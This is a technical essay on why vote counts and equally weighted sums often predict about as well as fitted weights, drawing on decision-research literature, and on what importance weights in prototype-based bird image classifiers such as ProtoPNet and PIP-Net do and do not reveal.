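Even when all parts are equally reliable, the share of the votes is a poor guide to confidence. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, shows what matters instead. If $h$ voters favour one of two equally likely answers and $k$ favour the other, the majority is right with probability

$$\frac{p^{\,h-k}}{p^{\,h-k}+(1-p)^{h-k}}$$

Only the difference $h-k$ matters. A vote of 507 to 493 is slightly stronger evidence than a vote of 12 to 0, because its margin is 14 instead of 12. This depends on each voter being equally reliable whichever answer is true. If voters recognise one answer better than the other, the total number of votes matters too.

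Keypoint counting scores each species by its share of the matches, so three matches out of four and six out of eight both score 0.75. But if only two species are in contention and every match has a reliability of 0.7, the majority is right with a probability of 84.5% in the first case and 96.7% in the second, both higher than the score.

The average accuracy of a count can mislead in the other direction, because a reader who knows only that average will trust a narrow result too much. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that a majority of 14 advisers, each with a reliability of 0.7, is right 93.8% of the time overall but 84.5% of the time after a vote of 8 to 6.

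Vote shares are also poor measures of confidence in real data. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 datasets in which several people had labelled the same items. The majority's share of the vote generally underestimated its probability of being right. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 12.0 percentage points. The theory predicts this underestimate, because with many voters of reliability 0.7, the majority's share settles near 70% while its accuracy approaches 100%.

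Weighting does not fully solve the problem. Dawid–Skene, a well-known method that estimates each person's error rates, was overconfident instead, with an average gap of 13.6 points. Singer and colleagues prove that the Bayesian vote gives correct probabilities, but the proof assumes that the reliabilities and the model behind them are right.

Counts are even harder to compare when the number of parts varies. *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) considers sources of evidence that support a true conclusion 90% of the time and a false one 20% of the time, when the conclusion has a prior probability of 20%. If two out of three sources support the conclusion, its probability is 39%. If two out of six do, it is about 0.1%, because the four that don't are evidence against it. A checklist that counts only supporting sources gives both cases two points. Counting the non-supporting sources as well would fix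 this if all sources were equally reliable. Wu shows that when reliabilities differ, changing the pass mark can't make a count rank the cases correctly unless the weights match the evidence each source provides.

### If the votes are not independent

Errors about different parts of the same photograph are rarely independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never influence each other can still err together because of a common cause, such as shared evidence or a noisy room. In a photograph of a bird, poor light or an unusual angle can cause errors about several parts at once.

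The log-odds weights are then no longer guaranteed to be best, because the value of a vote depends on which other parts agree with it. The calculated accuracies of the counts and the confidence for each margin also change. The beak is still right 90% of the time on its own and still separates some pairs of species better than others, but following it may no longer be the best rule.

Even when all voters are equally reliable, an equal-weight count may not be the best rule. Shapley and Grofman describe three voters, one of whom, chosen at random, is certain to be wrong. If each of the other two is right 90% of the time, every voter has the same overall reliability of 60%. All three can agree only when all are wrong, so a unanimous vote is always mistaken. The majority is right 81% of the time, and a rule that follows the majority but reverses unanimous votes is right 82% of the time. Image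 parts are more likely to have the opposite problem. Two overlapping patches of the same wing nearly always vote together, but the count treats them as two pieces of evidence.

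## Why equal weights often predict almost as well as fitted ones

The best weights for a vote depend on the parts' reliabilities, which nobody knows exactly. A program has to estimate the weights from examples, and with few examples the estimates can be so poor that a plain count does better. Psychologists noticed this in the 1970s when they compared equally weighted sums with multiple regression, the standard method of fitting weights to data. They call equal weighting "unit weighting", or "tallying" when it only counts the points for and against.

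### Dawes's comparison

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, summarised five comparisons that Dawes and Corrigan had published in 1974. The first used 11 questionnaire scores to predict whether doctors would later diagnose each of 861 psychiatric patients as neurotic or psychotic. The second and third predicted the grades of the same 90 graduate students in Illinois from 10 measures, but with different people as judges. The fourth used an exam score, earlier grades and the selectivity of each student's college to predict how teachers in Oregon would rate 111 students. The fifth was an artificial task in which experimenters had given ellipses a value that depended on size, shape and greyness.

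Dawes and Corrigan put all the predictors on a common scale and used common knowledge to set the direction of each one, so that a higher value always meant a higher expected outcome. They then tried equal weights and 10,000 sets of random weights for each example, keeping the directions fixed. The table shows the correlation between prediction and outcome, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for useless ones.

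| Outcome | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, new cases | Regression, same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Teachers' ratings | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Value of an ellipse | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

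The last column shows how well regression fits the cases used to set its weights. On new cases, it did worse than equal weights for grades and for teachers' ratings, but clearly better for diagnoses. The amount of data probably explains much of this difference, since there were 78 patients for each questionnaire score but only nine students for each measure in Illinois. An earlier talk, *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972), had already attributed the odd results to too few observations per variable. By 1979, Dawes advised that regression needs as many as 15 or 20 cases per predictor before its weights do better than equal ones.

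Equal weights also beat the average set of random weights in every row, and this is a mathematical necessity. If $m$ standardised predictors have correlations $r_1,\dots,r_m$ with the outcome, and $\bar r$ is the average correlation between pairs of predictors, their plain sum has a correlation with the outcome of

$$\frac{\sum_i r_i}{\sqrt{m+m(m-1)\,\bar r}}$$

The correlation between an equally weighted sum of standardized predictors and the outcome is at least as high as the average of the predictors' own correlations with it, $r_i$. For example, if five predictors each have a correlation of 0.3 with the outcome and 0.3 with one another, their sum has a correlation of 0.45 with the outcome. The same reasoning applies to models with random weights, because their average is the equally weighted model.

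### Why differently weighted sums agree

If two sets of weights rank the cases in nearly the same order, they must predict about equally well. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, gives a formula for how closely they agree. Take two standardised predictors that have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other. If the right weights are $w$ and $1-w$, the rightly weighted sum and the equally weighted sum have a correlation of

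$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2\,\big[1-2(1-\rho)\,w(1-w)\big]}}$$

In the last column of the table, the second predictor has no predictive value, and equal weighting is as wrong as it can be without getting the direction of a predictor's effect wrong.

| Correlation between predictors | Right weights 3 to 1 | Right weights 5 to 1 | Right weights 1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
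| −0.5 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| −0.9 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

When the predictors are unrelated or rise together, large errors in the weights do little damage. Decision theorists call this a flat maximum: accuracy is highest at the best weights but falls off slowly around them. The floor drops as predictors are added. With $k$ predictors that all have the same correlation $\rho$ with one another, and no negative weights, the lowest possible correlation with the equally weighted sum is

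$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}}$$

For ten predictors, this lower bound is 0.74 if $\rho$ is 0.5 and 0.32 if $\rho$ is 0. Einhorn and Hogarth derived a bound of this kind in 1975 and, as McClelland reports, concluded that estimating the weights was not worth the trouble for most regression problems.

Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, measured how much using the wrong weights reduces the share of the outcome's variance that a model explains. With one standardised predictor, using a weight $a$ instead of the right weight $\beta$ lowers that share by $(\beta-a)^2$, so a weight that is off by 0.1 lowers it by only one percentage point. With $k$ uncorrelated predictors, the losses add up. Wainer assumed that the right weights are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, replaced them all with 0.5, and arrived at an expected loss of $k/96$.

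The figure should be $k/48$, because Wainer's integral leaves out the division by the width of the interval. Stillwell and Edwards (1979), in *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making*, mention that Laughlin found errors in the estimate in 1978, though they still thought Wainer's conclusion tenable. The theorem also applies to fewer cases than it seems to. Uncorrelated predictors with weights in that range explain 27% of the variance each on average, so there can hardly be more than three of them. With three, equal weights lose about 6 of the 81 percentage points of variance explained.

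### What it costs to estimate the weights

The comparison so far has been with the right weights, but fitted weights are only estimates and partly reflect accidents in the data. According to Wainer, regression fits some of the noise, and a few extreme cases can change the weights a lot. Equal weights avoid both problems because they aren't estimated from the data.

For ordinary regression the average damage has a simple formula. If the best weights explain a share $R^2$ of the variance, and a program fits $k$ weights to $n$ cases with normally distributed predictors, it can expect to lose

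$$\frac{k\,(1-R^2)}{n-k-1}$$

on new cases. (This leaves out the constant term of the regression.) The loss shrinks as cases accumulate, whereas the loss from equal weighting stays the same however much data there is. Below are three invented sets of five uncorrelated predictors, whose right weights average 0.3 in each set. The last column shows how many cases it takes before fitted weights are as good as equal ones.

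| Right weights | Variance explained by right weights | By equal weights | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.25 | 45.5% | 45% | 551 |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.30, 0.20, 0.20 | 51% | 45% | 47 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 65% | 45% | 15 |

Fitted weights need over a hundred cases per predictor to predict better than equal ones when the predictors are about equally good, but only three per predictor when one predictor dominates. No single ratio of cases to predictors is right for every problem, so the 15 or 20 that Dawes recommends suits problems somewhere between the first two rows.

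The outcome's predictability matters too, since $1-R^2$ appears in the formula. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) reports Einhorn and Hogarth's finding that tallying succeeds when the best weights explain no more than half of the variance, there are ten cases or fewer per predictor, and the predictors correlate. *Fast and frugal forecasting* (Goldstein and Gigerenzer, 2009) gives almost the opposite of the last condition, reporting that tallying does relatively well when the predictors have little redundancy and differ little in validity. The conditions probably differ because tallying is being compared with different methods. Redundancy makes regression weights unstable, which helps tallying against regression. It also means the second and third predictors add little to the first, which helps a rule that uses only the best predictor.

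### Old cases and new ones

Gigerenzer and Brighton point out that the comparisons from the 1970s tested regression, but not equal weights, on new cases. This matters little if the direction of each predictor's effect is known beforehand, but if it must be estimated from the data, equal weighting can also produce errors. Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999) therefore tested both methods on new cases in 20 datasets, which had 7.7 predictors on average. Ten of the datasets came from a regression textbook. The task was to predict which of two things scored higher, for example which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate.

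Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) report the average results as percentages of correct answers. The take-the-best rule checks the predictors from most to least valid and decides by the first one on which the two things being compared differ.

| Method | Cases used for fitting | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 77 | 68 |
| Equal weights | 73 | 69 |
| Take-the-best | 75 | 71 |

Regression lost nine points on new cases, while the equal-weight count lost four and finished only one point ahead of regression. The single-reason rule beat them both. The results are good evidence that fitted weights can fail on small samples, but they give little support to the claim that equal weights are the best replacement.

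The contest also suited simple rules. Collins, in *Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and the ABC Research Group’s Simple Heuristics*, notes that only two of the datasets had more than 100 objects and many had between 10 and 30. The contest also used only yes-or-no versions of the predictors for regression. With the original numbers, regression was right on 76% of new cases, the same as take-the-best.

Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, explain what a count assumes. They start from ridge regression, which chooses the weights $w$ that minimise

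$$\lVert y-Xw\rVert^2+\theta\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $X$ holds the predictors and $y$ the outcomes. The first term is the error on the known cases. The second penalises large weights, and a larger $\theta$ penalises them more. In Bayesian terms, the penalty is a prior, an assumption about the weights before seeing any data. In this case, it assumes the weights are close to zero, with a typical spread $\eta$ that becomes smaller as $\theta$ grows.

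Parpart and colleagues added the assumption that the direction of every predictor is known, so no weight can change sign. They then let $\eta$ shrink towards zero, which makes the prior infinitely strong. All the weights shrink with it, but their ratios approach 1. For predictors that count in favour,

$$\lim_{\eta\to 0}\,E\!\left[\frac{w_j}{\eta}\,\Big|\,X,y\right]=\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}$$

which is the same number for every predictor and does not depend on the data. Multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change which of two totals is larger, so the limit is a plain tally. At the other end, a very weak prior gives regression with fixed signs. Someone who tallies is in effect so sure the predictors are equally good that no evidence could change the weights.

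On each of the same 20 datasets, a prior of medium strength did best at every training sample size. Ordinary regression also beat the tally in this test, where both methods were given the directions in advance. The tally's advantage in the earlier test seems to have come partly from regression getting directions wrong, which is a much worse error than getting sizes wrong.

A designer can favour equal weights without requiring them. *Robust priors for regularized regression* first fits an equal-weight tally and then penalises weights for departing from it, whereas ridge regression penalises them for departing from zero. The weights move away from equality when data are plentiful and stay close to it when data are scarce. This is sensible for prediction but loses the ease of counting, because nearly equal weights take as much work to add up as any others.

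### When predictors pull against each other

McClelland objects that the decisions people need help with are not typical cases. An admissions committee can easily choose a student with high scores and grades over one with low scores and grades, but it needs help comparing applicants who are strong on one and weak on the other. Once the committee sets aside every applicant who is worse than another on both, scores and grades are negatively correlated among those who remain, even if they were positively correlated among all applicants. In the examples McClelland considers typical of such decisions, the correlation lies between −0.7 and −1. If it is −0.93 and the right weights are 3 to 1, equal weights account for only 12.4% of the variance in the correctly weighted totals. At that correlation, using only the more important attribute is better than equal weighting if its share of the right weights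 exceeds 0.58.

Both sides of the debate cite Denver's choice of a new police bullet in the 1970s. Officials and critics could not agree on how to weigh a bullet's power to stop an attacker, the injury it caused and the danger to bystanders. Hammond and Adelman suggested weighting the three equally. The bullet they found this way stopped attackers better and injured people less than the one in use, and the city adopted it. Dawes presents this as a success for equal weights, but also notes that injury and danger to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so counting both roughly doubled the weight of harm. McClelland adds that the choice of weights matters most when the factors have a strong negative correlation, and stopping power and low injury had a correlation of −0.98. The new bullet was better than the old one on every count, so it would have scored higher under any positive weights,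 but different weights might have ranked another good candidate above it.

Two sets of totals can be highly correlated and still lead to different choices. Stillwell and Edwards invented eight cars with four attributes each, then removed the four that were worse than another car in every respect. For a buyer with weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the remaining cars' totals had a correlation of 0.90 with their equally weighted totals. But the car with the highest equally weighted total was worth 17.3% less than the best car by the buyer's own weights.

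They also report an unpublished simulation by Seaver with 1,000 options and five attributes, whose correct weights were 81, 49, 25, 9 and 1. Equally weighted totals had a correlation of 0.75 with the correct totals over all the options, and of 0.51 over the 100 options that no other option beat in every respect. With weights of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, the correlations were 0.97 and 0.96. These weights make the first attribute only nine times as important as the last, instead of 81 times, but they put the attributes in the right order.

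The photographs that a bird classifier might get wrong resemble McClelland's applicants. If all five parts point to the same species, any positive weights give the right answer. The weights matter only when the beak points to one species and the wing to another. A correlation calculated over all photographs mostly reflects the easy ones, where the parts all point to the same species.

### Checklists and point scores

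People made decisions by counting long before anyone studied why it works. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess predicted whether prisoners would succeed on parole with 21 yes-or-no items, each worth one point. Of the men with the best scores, 98% succeeded, compared with 24% of those with the worst. Gottfredson and Snyder (2005), in *The Mathematics of Risk Classification*, compared Burgess's method with fitted weights for use in juvenile courts. They built the models on 1,924 cases and tested them on 7,552 others. Even with this much data, fitting the weights improved prediction very little. The count had a correlation of 0.392 with the outcome, compared with 0.397 for multiple regression and 0.368 for logistic regression, which fits weights for yes-or-no outcomes.

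Burgess chose the items by judgement. Zhang, Morris and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Optimal Predictive Checklists*, let a computer choose them for medical decisions. The resulting checklist flags a patient if at least $M$ of its $N$ items hold. Let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if item $j$ holds for patient $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\lambda_j$ be 1 if the item is on the list. In simplified form, the computer solves

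$$\min_{\lambda,\,M,\,z}\;\sum_i z_i+\varepsilon\sum_j\lambda_j\qquad \lambda_j,z_i\in\{0,1\}$$

subject to

$$B z_i\ge M-\sum_j\lambda_jx_{ij}\quad\text{for patients who have the condition}$$

$$B z_i\ge \sum_j\lambda_jx_{ij}-M+1\quad\text{for patients who do not}$$

where $M$ is a whole number of at least 1 and $B$ is the number of candidate items. If a sick patient has fewer than $M$ points, the first constraint forces $z_i$ to be 1, which counts as an error. The second does the same for a healthy patient with $M$ points or more. The small penalty $\varepsilon$ favours short lists.

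RiskSLIM, a method by Ustun and Rudin, fits whole-number points instead. It chooses points $\lambda_j$ from a small range, such as −5 to 5, and a constant $b$ to minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_i\log\!\Big(1+e^{-y_i\left(b+\sum_j\lambda_jx_{ij}\right)}\Big)+C\cdot(\text{number of nonzero }\lambda_j)$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for patients with the condition and −1 for the rest. The first term is the error that logistic regression minimises, and $C$ sets the price of another item. AtomEx's card for school buses is a point score of this general kind.

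Points can express rules that a single count cannot, as Towell and Shavlik found. Suppose a patient needs treatment if symptom A is present, or if at least two of B, C and D are. A point score can express this rule by giving two points for A and one for each of the others, with a pass mark of 2. A checklist of all four symptoms with $M=2$ misses patients who have only A, and with $M=1$ it flags everyone who has only B. Since a checklist is a point score that allows only 0 and 1, the best point score can never make more errors than the best checklist on the cases used to build them, provided both minimise the same errors. On new cases the checklist can make fewer errors, for the same reason that a count can predict better than regression.

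Equal weights are less safe when a computer chooses the items from the data. Thirty candidate items allow 142,506 different lists of five, each with five possible pass marks, and the one that does best on a few hundred patients may do so by luck. Although every item on the list has the same fixed weight, sampling error still affects which items get a weight of 1 and which get 0. QPM has the same problem because it uses the training photographs to choose each bird species' five features from a pool of 50, which allows more than two million combinations.

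### What carries over to image classifiers

The case against fitted weights is strong for keypoint counting. By Dawes's rule of thumb, fitting a separate weight for every prototype keypoint on CUB-200 would require at least 240,000 photographs, about twenty times as many as the dataset has. The rule was meant for ordinary regression, and a penalty like the one in ridge regression would reduce the number, but hardly enough to make all those weights reliable.

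The argument is much weaker for a model with few elements and many training photographs. With five elements per class, ImageNet has about 256 training images for each weight, so sampling error is a minor concern. If a class has one highly distinctive part, equal weights reduce accuracy, and adding more data does not fix this.

Some elements, which statisticians call suppressor variables, are useful only with a negative weight. Stillwell and Edwards report from work by Keren and Newman that such elements can make equal weighting much worse, even for plain prediction. For example, a detector for black wings may also respond to brown wings in shadow. A measure of shadow is not evidence for any species, but subtracting it corrects the wing detector. A score that only adds up matching parts cannot use such an element.

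The psychologists were predicting grades and diagnoses, not describing a model, so none of these results concerns fidelity. Many of them also fitted weights to human judges' answers to describe how the judges reached their decisions. The fitted formulas imitated the judges well, and Dawes at first believed that they captured the essence of the judges' expertise. When random weights then predicted the outcomes at least as well as the fitted ones, Dawes concluded that linear models are "lousy models of human judgment", because they fit almost any data.

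The flat maximum also applies to neural networks. If a network gives a beak three times the weight of a wing, and the two are uncorrelated and vary equally, their unweighted sum has a correlation of 0.89 with the network's score. The sum would seem a good description of the network if judged by how well it predicts that score, but it would still give incorrect values for the effect of hiding either part.

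## What importance weights do and do not tell the reader

Showing the weights lets the reader redo the model's sum, and seems to make an explanation more faithful than a plain list of parts. But a reader who does the arithmetic correctly can still go wrong by assuming that the part with the larger weight matters more.

### ProtoPNet's table of points

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, gave ProtoPNet ten prototypes for each class, which makes 2,000 for the species in CUB-200. The activation of prototype $p_j$ depends on its distance to the closest patch $z$ of the photograph:

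$$f_j=\max_{z}\;\log\frac{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+\varepsilon}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the value finite when the match is perfect. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, squared distances of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0 give similarities of 0.7, 2.4, 4.6 and 9.2.

In the first stage of training, the weights of the last layer stay fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between a prototype and every other class. A match with the head of a clay-coloured sparrow therefore adds to that species' score and takes half as much from each of the other 199. After replacing each prototype with a real training patch, Chen and colleagues freeze everything else and fit the last layer by minimising

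$$\frac1n\sum_i \text{error}_i+\lambda\sum_{c}\;\sum_{j\notin P_c}|w_{cj}|$$

where $P_c$ is the set of prototypes that belong to class $c$. The second term pushes the negative weights towards zero. Chen and colleagues wanted the model to rely less on arguments that a bird is one species because it does not look like another. The penalty leaves out the weights between prototypes and their own class, so those can settle wherever the data take them.

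The explanation is a table of points. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the table lists the three strongest prototypes of the right species and the three strongest of a similar species.

| Prototype's species | Similarity | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied woodpecker | 6.499 | 1.180 | 7.669 |
| Red-bellied woodpecker | 4.392 | 1.127 | 4.950 |
| Red-bellied woodpecker | 3.890 | 1.108 | 4.310 |
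| Red-cockaded woodpecker | 2.452 | 1.046 | 2.565 |
| Red-cockaded woodpecker | 2.125 | 1.091 | 2.318 |
| Red-cockaded woodpecker | 1.945 | 1.069 | 2.079 |

The species' totals are 32.736 and 16.886. The six weights differ by at most 13%, while the largest similarity is more than three times the smallest. If all six weights were 1, the three prototypes shown for the red-bellied woodpecker would total 14.8, against 6.5 for the other species' three, instead of 16.9 against 7.0. At least in this example, the best-known weighted model weights its parts almost equally, and nearly all the difference between the species comes from the similarities.

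### PIP-Net's scoring sheet

*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) removed negative weights and brought the activations closer to a plain yes or no. For each patch of the photograph, the model divides a total of 1 among the prototypes, and training rewards giving nearly all of it to one prototype. A prototype's presence score is the largest share it gets from any patch, so it lies between 0 and 1. A class's score is the sum of the presence scores, each multiplied by the class's weight for that prototype. Nauta and colleagues call the layer that computes this sum a scoring sheet and interpret each weight as the relevance of a prototype to a class.

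To keep the sheet short, each class score $o$ is replaced during training with $\log(o^2+1)$. This keeps the classes in the same order but flattens high scores, so lowering the weights of irrelevant prototypes reduces the loss more than raising weights that are already large. On CUB-200, 99.3% of the weights become zero. That leaves each species with five or six of the 768 possible prototypes, and on average four of them are present in a photograph of the predicted species.

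A weight in PIP-Net is the most points that a part can add to a class's total, because a presence score cannot exceed 1. Since no weight is negative, a total near zero means that the program found hardly any of that class's parts. PIP-Net can therefore decline to answer. Nauta and colleagues trained it on Oxford Pets and set cut-offs that accepted 95% of the pet photographs. With the same cut-offs, it accepted only 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs.

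### Weights in newer prototype models

Most prototype models from 2025 and 2026 still learn their weights, but many restrict what those weights can be. *ProtoPointNet* (2026), which classifies three-dimensional dental scans, lets a prototype add only to its own class's score and subtract only from the scores of other classes. *Diverse by Design* (Lin and Wright, 2026) scores each species using only its own ten prototypes, so a match with another species' prototype cannot lower the score. *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* uses 96 prototypes shared between the two sexes, with no negative weights and no bias, and ranks the prototypes by their contributions instead of their weights.

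*Adaptive Prototype-based Interpretable Grading of Prostate Cancer* (2026) ranks prototypes by their average attention weights over all the slides of a given grade. The network calculates these weights separately for each tissue slide, so the ranking describes a typical slide and may not fit the one a doctor is looking at. *ProtoSolo* (2025) explains each class by a single key prototype, so the reader has no weights to compare.

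A short list of weighted parts can be accurate but still not be enough to determine the prediction. In *Beyond L2*, Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026) calculated how many activations a reader must know to be certain of the prediction. They list the prototypes from most to least activated, so the activation of every unlisted prototype must lie between the minimum possible value and the lowest value on the list. The list guarantees the prediction once the predicted class scores highest for all values in that range.

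On CUB-200, this took an average of 314 of the 2,000 prototypes for ProtoPNet and 18 for PIP-Net. ProtoPNet needed more because nearly every one of its prototypes has a small weight for every class, while most of PIP-Net's weights are zero. On Oxford Pets, however, PIP-Net needed more by the same method, 131 prototypes compared with 99 for ProtoPNet. These figures assume the worst case, where the unlisted prototypes all take the values that do the most damage, and this will rarely happen in practice. Still, they suggest that ProtoPNet's ten-line table for a species omits a lot that could matter.

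### Unequal weights with equal influence

Suppose a program accepts a bird as a member of a species if the bird's parts earn at least 51 points. The beak is worth 49 points, the crown 49 and the tail 2, and each part is either present or absent. No part is enough alone, but any two are, since even a crown and a tail make 51. The program therefore accepts the same birds as a checklist that requires any two of the three parts.

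One way to measure a part's influence is to find the share of combinations of the other parts in which adding it changes the answer. Political scientists call this the Banzhaf index and use it for parliaments and shareholders' meetings. The beak and crown can be present or absent in four combinations, and adding the tail changes the answer in the two where exactly one of them is present. The same is true of the beak and the crown when each is added to the other two parts. All three have an influence of one half, although the beak's weight is 24.5 times the tail's.

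The influence of the tail depends on the pass mark as well as the weights.

| Pass mark | What the bird needs | Influence of the tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | any one part | same as the others |
| 3–49 | beak or crown | none |
| 50–51 | any two parts | same as the others |
| 52–98 | beak and crown | none |
| 99–100 | all three parts | same as the others |

Raising the pass mark from 51 to 52 makes the tail irrelevant without changing any weight. A classifier that chooses among 200 species has no fixed pass mark, because a species only has to score higher than the runner-up. The runner-up's score changes with every photograph, so a part with a small weight may change the result for one photograph and make no difference to the next.

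Showing contributions does not solve this problem. When all three parts are present, their contributions are 49, 49 and 2, which are as misleading as the weights. Deletion tests work better if the experimenter records whether the decision changes instead of how far the score falls. If only the beak and tail are present, removing either one changes the decision. But when all three parts are present, removing just one never changes the decision, so an experimenter who tests only single deletions will conclude that every part is unimportant. The experimenter has to remove parts in combination, and testing every combination takes 32 versions of a photograph with five parts and 1,024 with ten.

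The equality also depends on yes-or-no activations. If the beak and tail each have an activation of 0.9, they total 45.9 points and the bird fails, but a beak and crown with the same activations total 88.2 and the bird passes. So when activations are real-valued, the larger weight does give the reader some information about how safely a bird passes.

### The same model on a different scale

Changing a feature's unit changes its weight but not its contribution, and rescaling an activation inside a classifier can have the same effect. If an engineer doubles the activation of a beak feature from 0.6 to 1.2 and halves its weight from 2 to 1, the feature still contributes 1.2 points, but a reader who looks at the weights will think it is half as important.

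A reader can at least see whether a car's length is in metres or centimetres, but features from a neural network have no units. Soria and colleagues point out that when similarity is a dot product, doubling a vector's length doubles the similarity at the same angle. They avoid the problem by giving every vector a length of 1, as *ProtoPointNet* also does.

Such a change doesn't affect class-specific importance, because the ratio between the beak's weights for species A and species B stays the same. But it does change the ratio between the weights of the beak and the wing for species A, which is the comparison that someone reading why the program classified the bird as A will mostly want to make.

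If a designer wants to show general importance instead of contributions to one photograph, the features need a common scale, not just an upper limit. Suppose the wing's similarity ranges from 0.1 to 0.9 across the photographs and the beak's only from 0.6 to 0.7. The wing, with a weight of 1, can then change the score by 0.8, while the beak, with a weight of 3, can change it by only 0.3.

Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of its feature corrects for this but undervalues rare parts. Suppose a red crown occurs in only one of 200 equally common species and a brown wing in 40, including the one with the red crown. Each part is recorded as present or absent and has a weight of 1 for that species. Across all the photographs, the standard deviations are 0.07 for the crown and 0.40 for the wing, so the wing seems nearly six times as important, even though the crown alone is enough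 to identify the species. If the designer uses only photographs of this species and one brown-winged look-alike, in equal numbers, the standard deviations are 0.5 for the crown and 0 for the wing. A normalised weight therefore means little unless the reader knows which photographs the designer used.

### Weights that the data cannot settle

If the beak and throat have the same activation $f$ in every photograph, their joint contribution is

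$$w_1f+w_2f=(w_1+w_2)f$$

If two inputs always have the same value, weights of 4 and 0, 2 and 2, or 0 and 4 give identical predictions, and no amount of such data can show which pair is right. The weights the reader sees therefore depend on the training method. A penalty on squared weights favours 2 and 2, because $2^2+2^2$ is less than $4^2$. A penalty on absolute weights is the same for all three pairs. Without a penalty, simple gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so weights that start equal remain equal.

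Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, explored how much freedom the weights have in real ProtoPNets. They froze the backbone and the prototypes and described all the last layers whose training loss $\ell$ stays below a limit $\theta$. Such a collection of nearly equally good models is a Rashomon set. Near the best weights $w^*$, the loss is approximately

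$$\ell(w)\approx\ell(w^*)+\tfrac12\,(w-w^*)^{\top}H\,(w-w^*)$$

where the matrix $H$ describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. The acceptable weights form an ellipsoid, which is long in the directions where the loss hardly rises. It follows that weight $j$ can lie anywhere in the range

$$w_j^*\pm\sqrt{2\,\big(\theta-\ell(w^*)\big)\,\big(H^{-1}\big)_{jj}}$$

When two parts vary equally and the loss is squared error, the width of this range depends on the correlation between the parts. The widths in the table are relative to the width for one of two uncorrelated parts, which is set to 1.

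| Correlation between the parts | Range of one weight | Range of the two weights' sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 0.9 | 2.29 | 1.03 |
| 0.99 | 7.09 | 1.00 |

As the parts become more alike, their separate weights become very uncertain, but their sum does not. This is a reason to group correlated parts and show one weight for the group.

One part can take over from another even if the two do not look alike. When Donnelly and colleagues removed prototype 414 from one of their bird models, the weight of prototype 415 roughly doubled, although the two prototypes were fairly different. They also removed up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes from models with six different backbones on three datasets, and test accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. A reader who saw only one of these models could not tell how easily its weights could have been different.

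Some prototypes are harder to replace. In a model that classifies skin lesions, Donnelly and colleagues found ten prototypes that duplicated others or responded to something other than the lesion. They could remove nine, but their method indicated that none of the nearly equally good last layers could do without the tenth. When they removed it anyway, accuracy fell from 70.4% to 57.9%. This result is better evidence of importance than a large weight because it holds for all of those last layers, not just the one that training happened to produce.

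Grouping parts that always agreed in training hides how the model behaves when they disagree in a new photograph. If a leaf completely hides the beak but the throat is fully visible, the throat earns 0 points with beak and throat weights of 4 and 0, 2 points with weights of 2 and 2, and 4 points with weights of 0 and 4. The separate weights therefore describe the model accurately, even though the data gave no reason to choose them. An engineer checking how the model handles hidden beaks needs them, but a birdwatcher should not use them to judge which parts distinguish the species.

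### Weighting a match by its closeness

The weight that Wickstrøm and colleagues considered and rejected for keypoint counting was the distance between the matched keypoints. This idea has a long history in nearest-neighbour classification, where a program finds the $k$ labelled examples closest to a new one and counts their classes. Dudani (1976), in *The Distance-Weighted k-Nearest-Neighbor Rule*, proposed giving closer neighbours more say. If the distances from nearest to farthest are $d_1,\dots,d_k$, neighbour $j$ gets the weight

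$$w_j=\frac{d_k-d_j}{d_k-d_1}$$

or 1 if all the distances are equal. The nearest neighbour always has a weight of 1 and the farthest a weight of 0. Suppose five neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the first two belong to class A and the rest to B. A count chooses B by three votes to two, while Dudani's rule chooses A by 1.75 to 0.75.

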